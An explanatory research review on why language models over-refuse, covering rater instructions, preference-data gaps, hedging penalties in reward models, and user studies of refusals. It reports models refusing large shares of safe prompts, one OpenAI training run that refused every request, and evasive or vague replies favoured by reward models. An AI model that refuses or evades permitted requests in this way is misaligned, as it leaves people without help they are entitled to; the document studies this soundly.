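In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside team (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) later sampled about 4,200 of the 42,000 replies that had been chosen as more harmless and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were failures, in which the model produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or did not know how to respond. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been chosen because the alternative was worse.

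These figures closely fit the table of shoplifting replies. When a rater correctly marks racist abuse as more harmful than gibberish, the gibberish becomes the preferred reply. The auditors did not dispute what the raters counted as harmful, and called the preference for a failed reply over a toxic one understandable. The auditors' own sorting is less certain than the decimals make it look, because only one person read each conversation.

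The auditors then trained two versions of each of three small, older models, one on the helpfulness labels alone and the other on the full set. They chose models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from Anthropic's data. They tested every version on XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes safe requests with alarming words. The refusal rates were as follows.

| Starting model | Safe prompts, helpfulness labels only | Safe prompts, full set | Unsafe prompts, helpfulness labels only | Unsafe prompts, full set |
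|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the harmlessness data made the models refuse more unsafe prompts, as Anthropic intended, but it also led them to refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the totals include replies that apologise for not understanding the question. That fits their explanation that the models had learned to imitate the failed replies that raters had preferred. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from the GPT-2 model trained on the full set, and in 0.1% from the version trained only on the helpfulness data.

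Careless rating could still have contributed. Anthropic chose its regular raters for how well they wrote and conversed, without checking how accurately they labelled. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually difficult.

The red-teaming also relied heavily on a larger group of less closely vetted workers, most of whom earned a fixed sum per task. Ganguli and colleagues report paying them $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, which took half an hour or less. At four turns per conversation, that allows at most 90 seconds to write each message, read two replies and choose between them. Random errors would have made the labels noisier without favouring refusals, but a rater in a hurry might have assumed that the longer reply was more harmful.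 The labels can't show how often that happened, but the audit shows that accurate raters would have left the same gap, because they could only choose between the two replies on the screen.

### Anthropic, December 2022: blaming the raters and changing the instructions

Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) presented a way to train a harmless model without human harmlessness labels. They wanted to get rid of evasive replies. Their earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions, and one objectionable message could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They wrote that this was ultimately because evasiveness "was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers".

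Later in the same paper, they attributed more of the lean to the task. They wrote that Anthropic had simply asked raters about harmlessness, and that this had probably produced many labels favouring evasion. A footnote adds that asking raters to choose the more harmful reply may also have been a cause. Anthropic left out these qualifications in *Constitutional AI*, a summary for policymakers from April 2023. The company wrote there that crowdworkers "often reward evasive responses to unethical requests" and did not mention what it had asked them to do.

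For the December paper, Anthropic also changed the instructions for raters comparing finished models. If two replies were similarly harmless, raters now had to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent one to the more evasive one. The researchers collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 versions of their models and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. As with a reward model's scores, only the difference between scores matters. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 200-point lead wins about 76%.

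In the April paper, the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored far higher on harmlessness than the model trained on helpfulness labels alone. Under the new instructions the gap was much smaller. Bai and colleagues suspected that it shrank because raters were now penalising evasive replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an instruction to raters could change the result. Suppose raters compare a cautious model with a helpful-only model on 100 harmful requests. On 50 of them, the helpful-only model gives dangerous advice and loses. On the other 50, both replies are harmless, but the cautious model's reply is canned. If raters have no rule for these pairs and split them evenly, the cautious model wins 75 comparisons and leads by about 191 Elo points. If raters are told to prefer the more thoughtful reply, the helpful-only model wins all 50 of these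 pairs and the two models tie.

### How far the changed scores support the view

The raters had changed along with the instructions. Anthropic had earlier recruited through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two general marketplaces for online work, but it used Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for the new comparisons. The underlying models had also improved. Comparing the two papers therefore can't show how much of the shift came from the new wording. Measuring that would have required giving the same raters the same pairs under both sets of instructions.

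A comparison within the December paper avoids part of this problem. As training continued, the harmlessness score of the model trained on both kinds of label began to fall, even though a second measure showed the same model becoming steadily less harmful. For the second measure, Anthropic used a language model trained to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successfully a rater had provoked harmful behaviour. The test covered 64 difficult prompts, with 256 replies to each.

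Raters seem to have marked the model down for something other than harm, and evasiveness is the obvious candidate because their instructions told them to penalise it. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the wording of instructions can change which reply raters prefer. But it is indirect, because Bai and colleagues did not count evasive replies at each stage of training, and they warn that the 0-to-4 scores may be poorly calibrated.

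The new instructions also applied only to testing. The human labels used to train the model still came from the earlier period, so the experiment does not show that better instructions would have produced a less evasive model.

Anthropic replaced those labels with the judgements of a language model, which compared pairs of replies using one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. Several differences could explain this. A language model doesn't get tired or worry about a reviewer, the question it answered was different from the one put to human raters, and the assistant had already been trained on harmless replies that were rarely evasive.

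With too much training, the model also became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Its behaviour seemed to improve when the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. The same kind of labeller was following different wording, but that labeller was a machine, and the researchers judged the improvement by eye.

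### OpenAI, November 2024: experienced raters with detailed guidelines

If vague questions lead raters to favour refusals and evasive answers, detailed guidelines should help. OpenAI had provided some since its InstructGPT project. Under the instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters were to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against one another in specified ways. When two responses were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to judge which was more likely to harm the user, and record a tie if that was unclear.

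The safety study by Mu and colleagues went much further. Its raters knew OpenAI's content and behaviour policies and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. They generated four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. If the model should refuse a request, a perfect short refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and a response containing forbidden material scored 1. Raters also had to supply an ideal response, which they could write themselves.

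The researchers trained one model on these labels together with ordinary helpfulness data. They compared it with a helpful-only model and a third model trained with their own method, rule-based rewards. Members of the team then judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Model | Did not over-refuse | Gave no unsafe content | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 95.8 |
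| With human safety labels | 84.7% | 100.0% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is low if either is low. By this measure, the model did worse with the experts' labels than without them. The model trained with them produced no unsafe content, but it refused 15.3% of the requests it should have met, compared with 1.9% for the helpful-only model. The problem was smaller on the XSTest prompts, where the model trained on human safety labels answered 95.5% and the other two answered 99.5%.

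Rule-based rewards turn the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgemental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from the ordinary reward model:

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability)

As an invented example, suppose a safe request receives an answer scoring 1.0 for helpfulness and a refusal scoring 0.8, and the statement "refuses" has a weight of −2. If the grader assigns the statement a 95% probability of being true of the refusal, the refusal's total falls to 0.8 − 1.9 = −1.1. If the grader assigns it a 2% probability for the answer, the answer's total falls only to 0.96. The gap between the two grows from 0.2 to about 2.1. The real weights come from a fitting procedure that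 adds a penalty whenever a better response fails to outscore a worse one by at least 1.

Raters' failure to learn the policy can't explain the result. A developer can also correct for labels that favour refusals without replacing them. When Mu and colleagues added rule-based rewards to the reward model trained on human safety labels, a medium-sized model over-refused about 16 percentage points less often.

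### The run that refused everything

The 84.7% figure comes from a second attempt. After the first training run on the human labels, the model refused every request in the evaluation set that it should have answered. It also had a perfect safety score, which any model would get by refusing everything.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to examples missing from the data. When the model should refuse a request, raters naturally included a good refusal and scored it highly. But only about a third of the safe requests had a refusal with a low score, and without one the reward model would have no evidence that refusing was wrong.

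The training set had 2,679 requests of each kind, so about 2,700 trained the reward model to favour refusals and only about 900 trained it to mark them down. The researchers found that the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. These safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet the imbalance was enough to make the language model refuse everything. Explaining how a small difference in the labels can have such a large effect requires looking at the later stages of training.

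The researchers had asked raters for a varied set of responses, but they had not specified how many safe requests should have a refusal among their responses. To repair the data, they replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

The raters in the original data might have ranked all four responses to each request exactly as a careful expert would, and so shown no lean by the usual definition. The model would still have learned to refuse, because the data did not include the responses that would have taught it otherwise.

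The missing examples do not fully explain the over-refusal. After the repair, every safe request had a low-ranked refusal, but the model still over-refused 15.3% of the time. The 50 stock refusals may have been too few to represent all the ways a model can decline, or the raters may have been too cautious about borderline requests. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether effort shaped the examples

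A defender of the effort explanation can accept this history and argue that effort explains why the refusals were missing. Raters generated responses with a model trained only to be helpful, which would seldom refuse a safe request by itself. To get a refusal, a rater had to instruct the model to give one or keep regenerating until one appeared. Collecting four answers of varying quality took less work. Raters who were satisficing would have stopped there, which would have left the gap that the researchers found.

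This is plausible, but it differs from the claim about quick refusals and slow answers. Raters who took this shortcut would have handled fewer refusals, and might never have preferred a refusal to a good answer. Effort would have mattered by affecting which responses existed, before anyone compared them.

Conscientious raters could have left the same gap. Someone asked for varied responses to a question about baking bread might work hard to produce an excellent recipe, a vague one, a rude one and one with the wrong oven temperature. The rater could not have known from the instructions that this varied set lacked a refusal. Only the developer can see that the whole collection has three good refusals for every bad one, because a rater sees one request at a time.

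An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group of raters generous paid time and the original instructions, and another group the usual time and a rule that they must supply a refusal for every safe request. If the first group still supplied refusals for only a third of the safe requests, lack of effort would not be the main cause. Mu and colleagues had no reason to run such an experiment, since they could repair the data without knowing the cause.

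Some developers now rely less on raters to judge refusals. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used templates to generate refusals of safe prompts and included them in the preference data as the losing responses. Kim and Kumar had a language model check separately for refusals of harmless prompts, and averaged its score with that of an ordinary reward model.

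## The view that people prefer answers to refusals

Most people who see an answer and a refusal prefer the answer. Researchers have found this in votes on a public website and in experiments with paid participants, and logs of real conversations mostly support this finding. If raters share this preference, training on their labels should lead a model to answer, and over-refusal must have some other cause.

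### Fifty thousand votes

Visitors to Arena, the public site for comparing models, vote on responses to their own prompts. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these votes. Each came from a single-prompt conversation, so later messages could not have affected the choice. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a small language model to sort the rest. The model's labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the responses held back for testing.

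In this scheme, an ethical refusal cites safety, the law or propriety. A technical refusal cites something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price. A disclaimer raises one of these concerns but then attempts the task.

| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an attempt | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
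| Technical disclaimer, then an attempt | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of their votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that means a score about 1.8 lower than the alternatives they faced, so a reward model trained on these votes would learn to penalise refusals heavily. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for response length, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, so weaker models do not explain the result. A technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 21 points.

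Many of these refusals were unwarranted. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags potentially harmful text, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Careful judges would probably have voted against refusals to these prompts too.

Refusals won 11% of visitors' votes on flagged prompts, compared with 7% on unflagged ones. On the 443 prompts that the tool flagged as illicit, refusals won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%, so they won only about 31% of the votes that weren't ties. If a policy required a refusal every time, many of these visitors erred towards answers, the opposite of a lean towards refusals, although some refusals may have lost to a better-worded refusal.

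An increase of one standard deviation in length also raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by 9 percentage points. This counts against the idea that people like refusals because they are quick to read, though Arena's visitors are unpaid and have no quota to meet.

Refusals can also send people to a competitor. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model how people choose between language models. They found that strict moderation by proprietary models lets weaker open-source ones compete for risky prompts.

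### Two experiments on satisfaction

An Arena vote doesn't record why the visitor wanted the answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, controlled for this by giving participants a motive. They recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and each participant rated eight responses. For a request about how to make fire without matches, some participants read that they were preparing for a camping trip, and others that they might need to burn evidence of a crime.

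The responses followed five strategies: full compliance, partial compliance, redirection to a safer topic, refusal with an explanation, and direct refusal. Partial compliance meant a deliberately vague reply that seemed cooperative. It was an evasive answer because it left out the useful details without saying so.

Participants rated full compliance best whatever motive they were given. The motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings, while the response and how well it matched their expectations explained far more. Direct refusals scored worst on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusals did. Participants given a bad motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those given an innocent one.

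However, participants never had to judge a dangerous response, and danger is the main reason for refusing. Zheng and colleagues worded the requests neutrally and screened every response for harmful content. For example, the response to the imaginary arsonist gave only ordinary advice about lighting fires. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested refusals against answers that really were false. The 599 participants, also from Prolific, each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each question came with a true answer, a false answer or a refusal. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two other groups saw two, and those in the remaining two groups saw four. Within each pair of groups, one saw refusals with no explanation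 and the other saw refusals with a short reason, such as conflicting information.

Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. The reported averages work out at roughly 3.8 out of 5 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.2 for refusals without a reason. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

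People gave false answers an average accuracy rating of about 3.1, compared with about 3.9 for true ones, so a typical participant doubted a false answer but still thought it might be right. This is a weaker finding than a preference for known falsehoods, but it is still a bad sign for preference labels, because raters often can't be sure an answer is wrong either.

Participants gave the system no credit for caution when it refused, and thought its other answers were no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. This may have been reasonable, since every question had a known answer that the system could have given instead of refusing.

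### Whether users carry on after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied users' behaviour rather than the opinions recorded in ratings and votes, using conversation logs from 15 models to estimate whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message.

Simply comparing users who were refused with users who got answers would be misleading, because models refuse some kinds of prompt more often than others. In this invented example, a model receives 100 milder prompts and 100 riskier ones.

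| Prompt | Response | Conversations | Users who continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | Answer | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Milder | Refusal | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Riskier | Answer | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Riskier | Refusal | 80 | 16 (20%) |

For each kind of prompt, users are only 5 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The overall gap is 20 points (45% continue after an answer and 25% after a refusal) because people who send riskier prompts tend to leave early anyway, and the model refuses their prompts more often.

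Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in how models choose their words, which means the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In the logs, for example, two conversations with the model Vicuna-13b began with the same request for a violent gangster's speech. One user left after the model refused, and the other continued after it complied. Because chance decided which user got the refusal, as in a randomized experiment, the average difference across many such cases estimates the effect of refusing.

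Exact duplicates are scarce. Kireyev therefore converted each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its content and added a score for how risky it looked. Statistical models then used these to estimate how likely each prompt was to draw a refusal, and how likely its sender was to continue after either response. The quantity of interest is

effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here E is the average over conversations in which the model refused (T = 1). Y(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. Only Y(1) is observed in these conversations, so Y(0) is estimated from similar conversations in which the model answered.

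Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so there were 19 combinations of model and conversation set. Thirteen had enough data to pass Kireyev's test for precision. In seven of these, refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and smaller for later versions, at 13.4 points for November 2023 and 9.8 for January 2024.

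The other six combinations showed no clear effect, but some are better evidence than others that refusals are harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimate was a loss of 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3, so any effect was tiny. For GPT-4o-mini on riskier prompts, the interval ran from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8, so a large loss is still possible.

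GPT-3.5 Turbo had the only sizeable positive estimate, a gain of 8.2 points, with an interval from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev traced the apparent gain to persistent users, who repeated or escalated the request in 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal. They kept talking because they had not got what they wanted, and some satisfied users will have left after a good answer, so continuing a conversation is a poor measure of approval.

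The method assumes that the text and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. They could miss signs of an attempted jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

The penalty for refusing also depended on who was asking. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample weighted towards riskier prompts. Arena visitors were also somewhat more tolerant of refusals on flagged prompts. Safety raters spend much of their time on risky prompts, so an average over all users probably overstates how much they would dislike refusals.

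### Raters' labels on hedged answers

The evidence on hedging is closer to rating work because it includes preference labels. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for phrases that express doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or emphasise certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the winning texts and 5.02% of the losing ones, so a hedged text won about 47% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

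The penalty is small, and raters were not simply rewarding confidence, since emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in losing texts (2.95%) than in winning ones (2.72%).

Zhou and colleagues used a reward model trained on these datasets to score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common opening phrases. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The preference in the labels is much weaker, so the scores are a poor guide to how much raters dislike hedging.

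The penalty persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (March 2026), tested five models, including the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. It measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, before and after adding a phrase of doubt to the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for the older model and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer ones, an average of 22.6 points across all five.

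Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of school mathematics problems. Fein and colleagues then removed the part of each model's internal activity that tracked hedging, and all five penalties for hedging moved to within four points of zero. The penalties seem to have come largely from the wording.

A hedged answer counts as an answer if it supplies what the user asked for. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott" gives the capital of Mauritania. An admission of not knowing expresses doubt without giving an answer, so raters who dislike doubt would probably dislike it too, though neither study tested this directly. Anthropic's 2022 reward model had already given lower scores to some honest admissions of ignorance.

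Marking down every hedge also discards useful information. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants decided whether to rely on a system's answers to difficult questions about capitals. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, they soon learned to use the hedges and made the right decision 97% of the time.

### Whether vague replies escape the penalty

A blunt refusal is easy to spot, but a vague reply can look like an answer, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may not notice what is missing. People might therefore mark down refusals but not evasive answers.

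Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested vagueness on 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. They had GPT-4o write two versions of each answer, of roughly the same length. One mentioned many aspects of the subject without explaining any, and the other explained the most relevant aspect in depth. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time on average. Their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the comparisons, because people chose the vague version much less often.

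However, those people were three of the paper's own authors. Bharadwaj and colleagues used Prolific raters for their tests of length, jargon, lists and flattery, but judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew the subject and what the study was about. The result shows that experts can recognise a vague answer and mark it down, but the ordinary raters whose labels matter here might have missed the difference.

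In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, the relation between vagueness and the winning label was close to the one in the experts' judgements. This suggests that the original labels didn't favour vagueness much either, although language models helped to identify the vague responses in that sample.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people with no special knowledge liked vague replies, a form of partial compliance, less than full answers but much more than direct refusals. Reward models often ranked the vague replies last.

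| Comparison | What people preferred | What reward models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer or vague reply to a neutral-sounding request | Full answer | Varied with the model and the user's motive |
| Vague reply or direct refusal of the same request | Vague reply | Often the refusal, when the user's motive was bad |
| Specific or vague answer to a technical question | Specific answer, in the experts' judgement | Vague answer, about 61% of the time |

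The difference between two kinds of vagueness may explain why reward models seem inconsistent. The technical replies were broad overviews that sounded thorough, while the partial replies were noncommittal and gave limited information. A reward model that rewards apparent thoroughness would score the first kind high and the second low.

Human raters probably penalise vague replies less than refusals, and may not penalise them at all when they don't know the subject. In the painkiller example, a rater without medical training would see at once that "please ask a pharmacist" doesn't answer the question, but might accept two paragraphs about being careful with medicines. Testing this would require non-specialists to compare vague and specific answers whose quality experts had already judged.

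### From users to paid raters

Evidence about what users prefer can't settle what paid raters will choose. Users want what they asked for, while a rater judges a request that somebody else wrote, often chosen because it is risky, under a policy that may forbid the answer. A user may be pleased to get a working recipe for a dangerous chemical, but a rater who approves it has made a serious mistake.

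The studies differ from rating work in several ways, however, and not all of them matter equally.

| People making the choice | Whose request it was | What they did | Risk in approving an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | Their own | Chose the better response or a tie | None to the voter |
| Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study | The researchers', with an assigned motive | Rated one response at a time | None, since every response was harmless |
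| Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study | The researchers' | Rated one response at a time | The answer might be false, at no cost to the participant |
| Users in Kireyev's logs | Their own | Continued or left | None to the user |
| Paid safety raters | Often someone else's | Compare responses under instructions | A reviewer may object, and the model may learn to do harm |

The two experiments weaken the argument that people dislike refusals only when they want the answer themselves. Their participants were paid strangers, recruited from a site that researchers also use to find raters, and they judged answers to questions they hadn't written. Nahar and colleagues' participants gave refusals the lowest scores even though they were paid a flat $2.94 and could raise their hourly earnings by hurrying. The median participant finished in under 17 minutes, which allows at most about 55 seconds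 per question because that time also covered other questionnaires. That is close to the pace that one of Google's raters described.

Working fast for money on someone else's question therefore isn't enough to make people like refusals. This counts against the simplest version of the effort explanation, which says that tired raters like quick, harmless replies. It doesn't rule out other versions, because rating a refusal as unsatisfying takes no effort, and nobody in that study had to read a long answer before choosing between it and a refusal. The results also don't rule out the blame explanation, because none of the four studies penalised people for approving a harmful answer.

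The wording of the question matters too. Nahar and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with the system's answer, and a refusal is almost bound to score badly on that question. Anthropic's harmlessness raters were choosing the more harmful of two replies, so a refusal was almost bound to do well because they would rarely pick it. The same person could give both judgements without changing their preferences. The view that people prefer answers is therefore strongest for helpfulness labels on ordinary requests, where raters answer much the same question as a user, and weakest for safety labels, which are the most likely to teach a model to refuse.

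An experiment could measure how much the rater's position matters by giving the same pairs of answers and refusals to three groups: the people who wrote the prompts, paid raters told only to choose the better response, and paid raters with a safety policy and a reviewer. The prompts would include both harmless and forbidden requests. If the first two groups chose alike and the third chose more refusals of harmless requests, the cause would be the policy or the reviewer. If the second group chose more refusals than the prompt writers, judging someone else's request would be part of the cause.

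## Whether careless rating leans toward refusal

The explanation based on effort and blame holds only if careless raters err mostly towards refusals. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judge how harmful a text is. In several of them, raters who seem less careful or more tired report less harm, which would make them more likely to approve answers. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks.

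### Raters who contradict themselves

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored models' replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters imagined an assistant giving a helpful and accurate reply to each of the same 150 prompts, and scored how harmful that would be from 0 to 100.

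Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%.

Some of this inconsistency is legitimate, because a rater may fairly give different scores to different replies. The team examined 136 inconsistent pairs from PRISM more closely, and only 65 of them had the same reply as well as the same prompt. Only 44 pairs remained when the team also required both replies to come from the same model.

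They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning scores with no stable opinion behind them. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which the rater formed on the spot. Most of the rest were measurement artifacts, where the rater had probably misread the reply or misunderstood the task.

| What the rater scored | The same rater's scores | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting, answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 | Non-attitude |
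| A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game | 89, 15 | Non-attitude |
| A neutral reply to the question whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Constructed preference |
| A suggestion to change the subject during a conversation about slavery | 90, 59 | Constructed preference |
| A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Measurement artifact |

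The replies about West and slavery are both non-answers. Asked about West, the model said it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character requires looking at what they say and do over time. A rater could see this as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. The 33-point difference shows how unstable a judgement of an evasive answer can be, but not whether haste pushes the score up or down. The 44 pairs also can't show how common such swings are, because the team kept only pairs with large differences.

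Unstable scores don't always bias the average, as two pairs of prompts from PluriHarms show. The two prompts in the first pair asked, in different words, for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For this pair, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The second pair asked how to find weaknesses in software, and 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. But the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, because the individual differences largely cancelled out.

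### More consistent raters gave higher harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across all raters, inconsistency correlated with average harm score at −0.65, which is strong for data of this kind. The team concluded that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive judgements, and reported that filtering them out flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

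On its face, this counts against the effort explanation. If inconsistent raters are careless, then careless raters see less harm in requests and should have less reason to prefer a refusal.

The effects of filtering are smaller than those headline figures suggest. The difference between the two halves is 13.2 points, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To reach a verdict, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% matches the sum of the two, 28 prompts, rather than the 17 changed by filtering out inconsistent raters.

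### Why a strict rater can look consistent

The larger problem is the measure of inconsistency, which differs from the one used for the pairs. Language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the team then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

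Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as between themes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

But a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to extreme, so prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores. The table below uses invented scores for five prompts about self-harm, ordered from mild to severe. It assumes that random sets of either rater's scores have a variance of 800.

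| | Rater who weighs each prompt | Rater who reacts to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| Average | 50 | 90 |
| Variance | 800 | 0 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 1 | 0 |

The rater who reacts to the subject gets a perfect ratio and is the stricter of the two, but may have read no further than the word "self-harm". This is similar to what survey respondents did when they gave all 13 qualities in a child the same rating. If many PluriHarms raters took this shortcut, the correlation would mean that some careless raters are strict.

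The scale's upper limit causes a similar problem. A rater whose scores average 50 can have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) as high as 50, but one whose scores average 90 can't exceed 30. Dividing by the rater's own overall variance removes only part of this effect. A strict rater's scores for dangerous subjects cluster near 100, while low scores for harmless prompts keep the overall variance high, so the ratio falls. A simulation could show how much of the correlation comes from this limit, by giving strict and lenient raters equally random errors and calculating the same ratio.

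Differences in education don't seem to explain the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues found that education, like every other trait they tested, predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. More educated raters could have looked both inconsistent and lenient, because people with more education gave more varied ratings in the 1980 survey of American adults, and Li and colleagues found that more educated raters gave somewhat lower harm scores.

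It is also doubtful that the inconsistent raters were careless. Li and colleagues had excluded eight of their 108 participants for failing attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention is not the main cause, because the contradictions persist among people who pass such checks and vary with the content and its wording.

Scoring a prompt's harm is different from choosing a refusal. One of the prompts that most divided the PluriHarms raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater could score that request as quite harmful and still choose a careful, supportive answer over a refusal, while another could think it harmless and choose the refusal because it was quicker to read. The correlation is a reason to doubt that careless raters are always cautious, but it doesn't show that they favour answers.

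### Layout and fatigue in harm labelling

The hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues compared five layouts, and the one that needed the fewest clicks produced the fewest harm labels. Each rater was randomly assigned a layout, so this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between raters would be.

That layout let raters tick hate speech, offensive language or both. Kern and colleagues could not separate two possible reasons for the low rates. Some raters may have ticked one label and moved on when both applied. Others may have focused too much on the difference between hateful and merely offensive language because they saw the two options together. Only the first reason involves saving effort. The hate-speech button always came first, and the team later wished they had also tested the reverse order.

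Question order also affects ratings. In the earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when asked about it first and 39.3% when asked about it second. Raters might therefore choose refusals more often if a preference form asks "Is either response harmful?" before asking which is better, rather than after. Nobody seems to have tested this.

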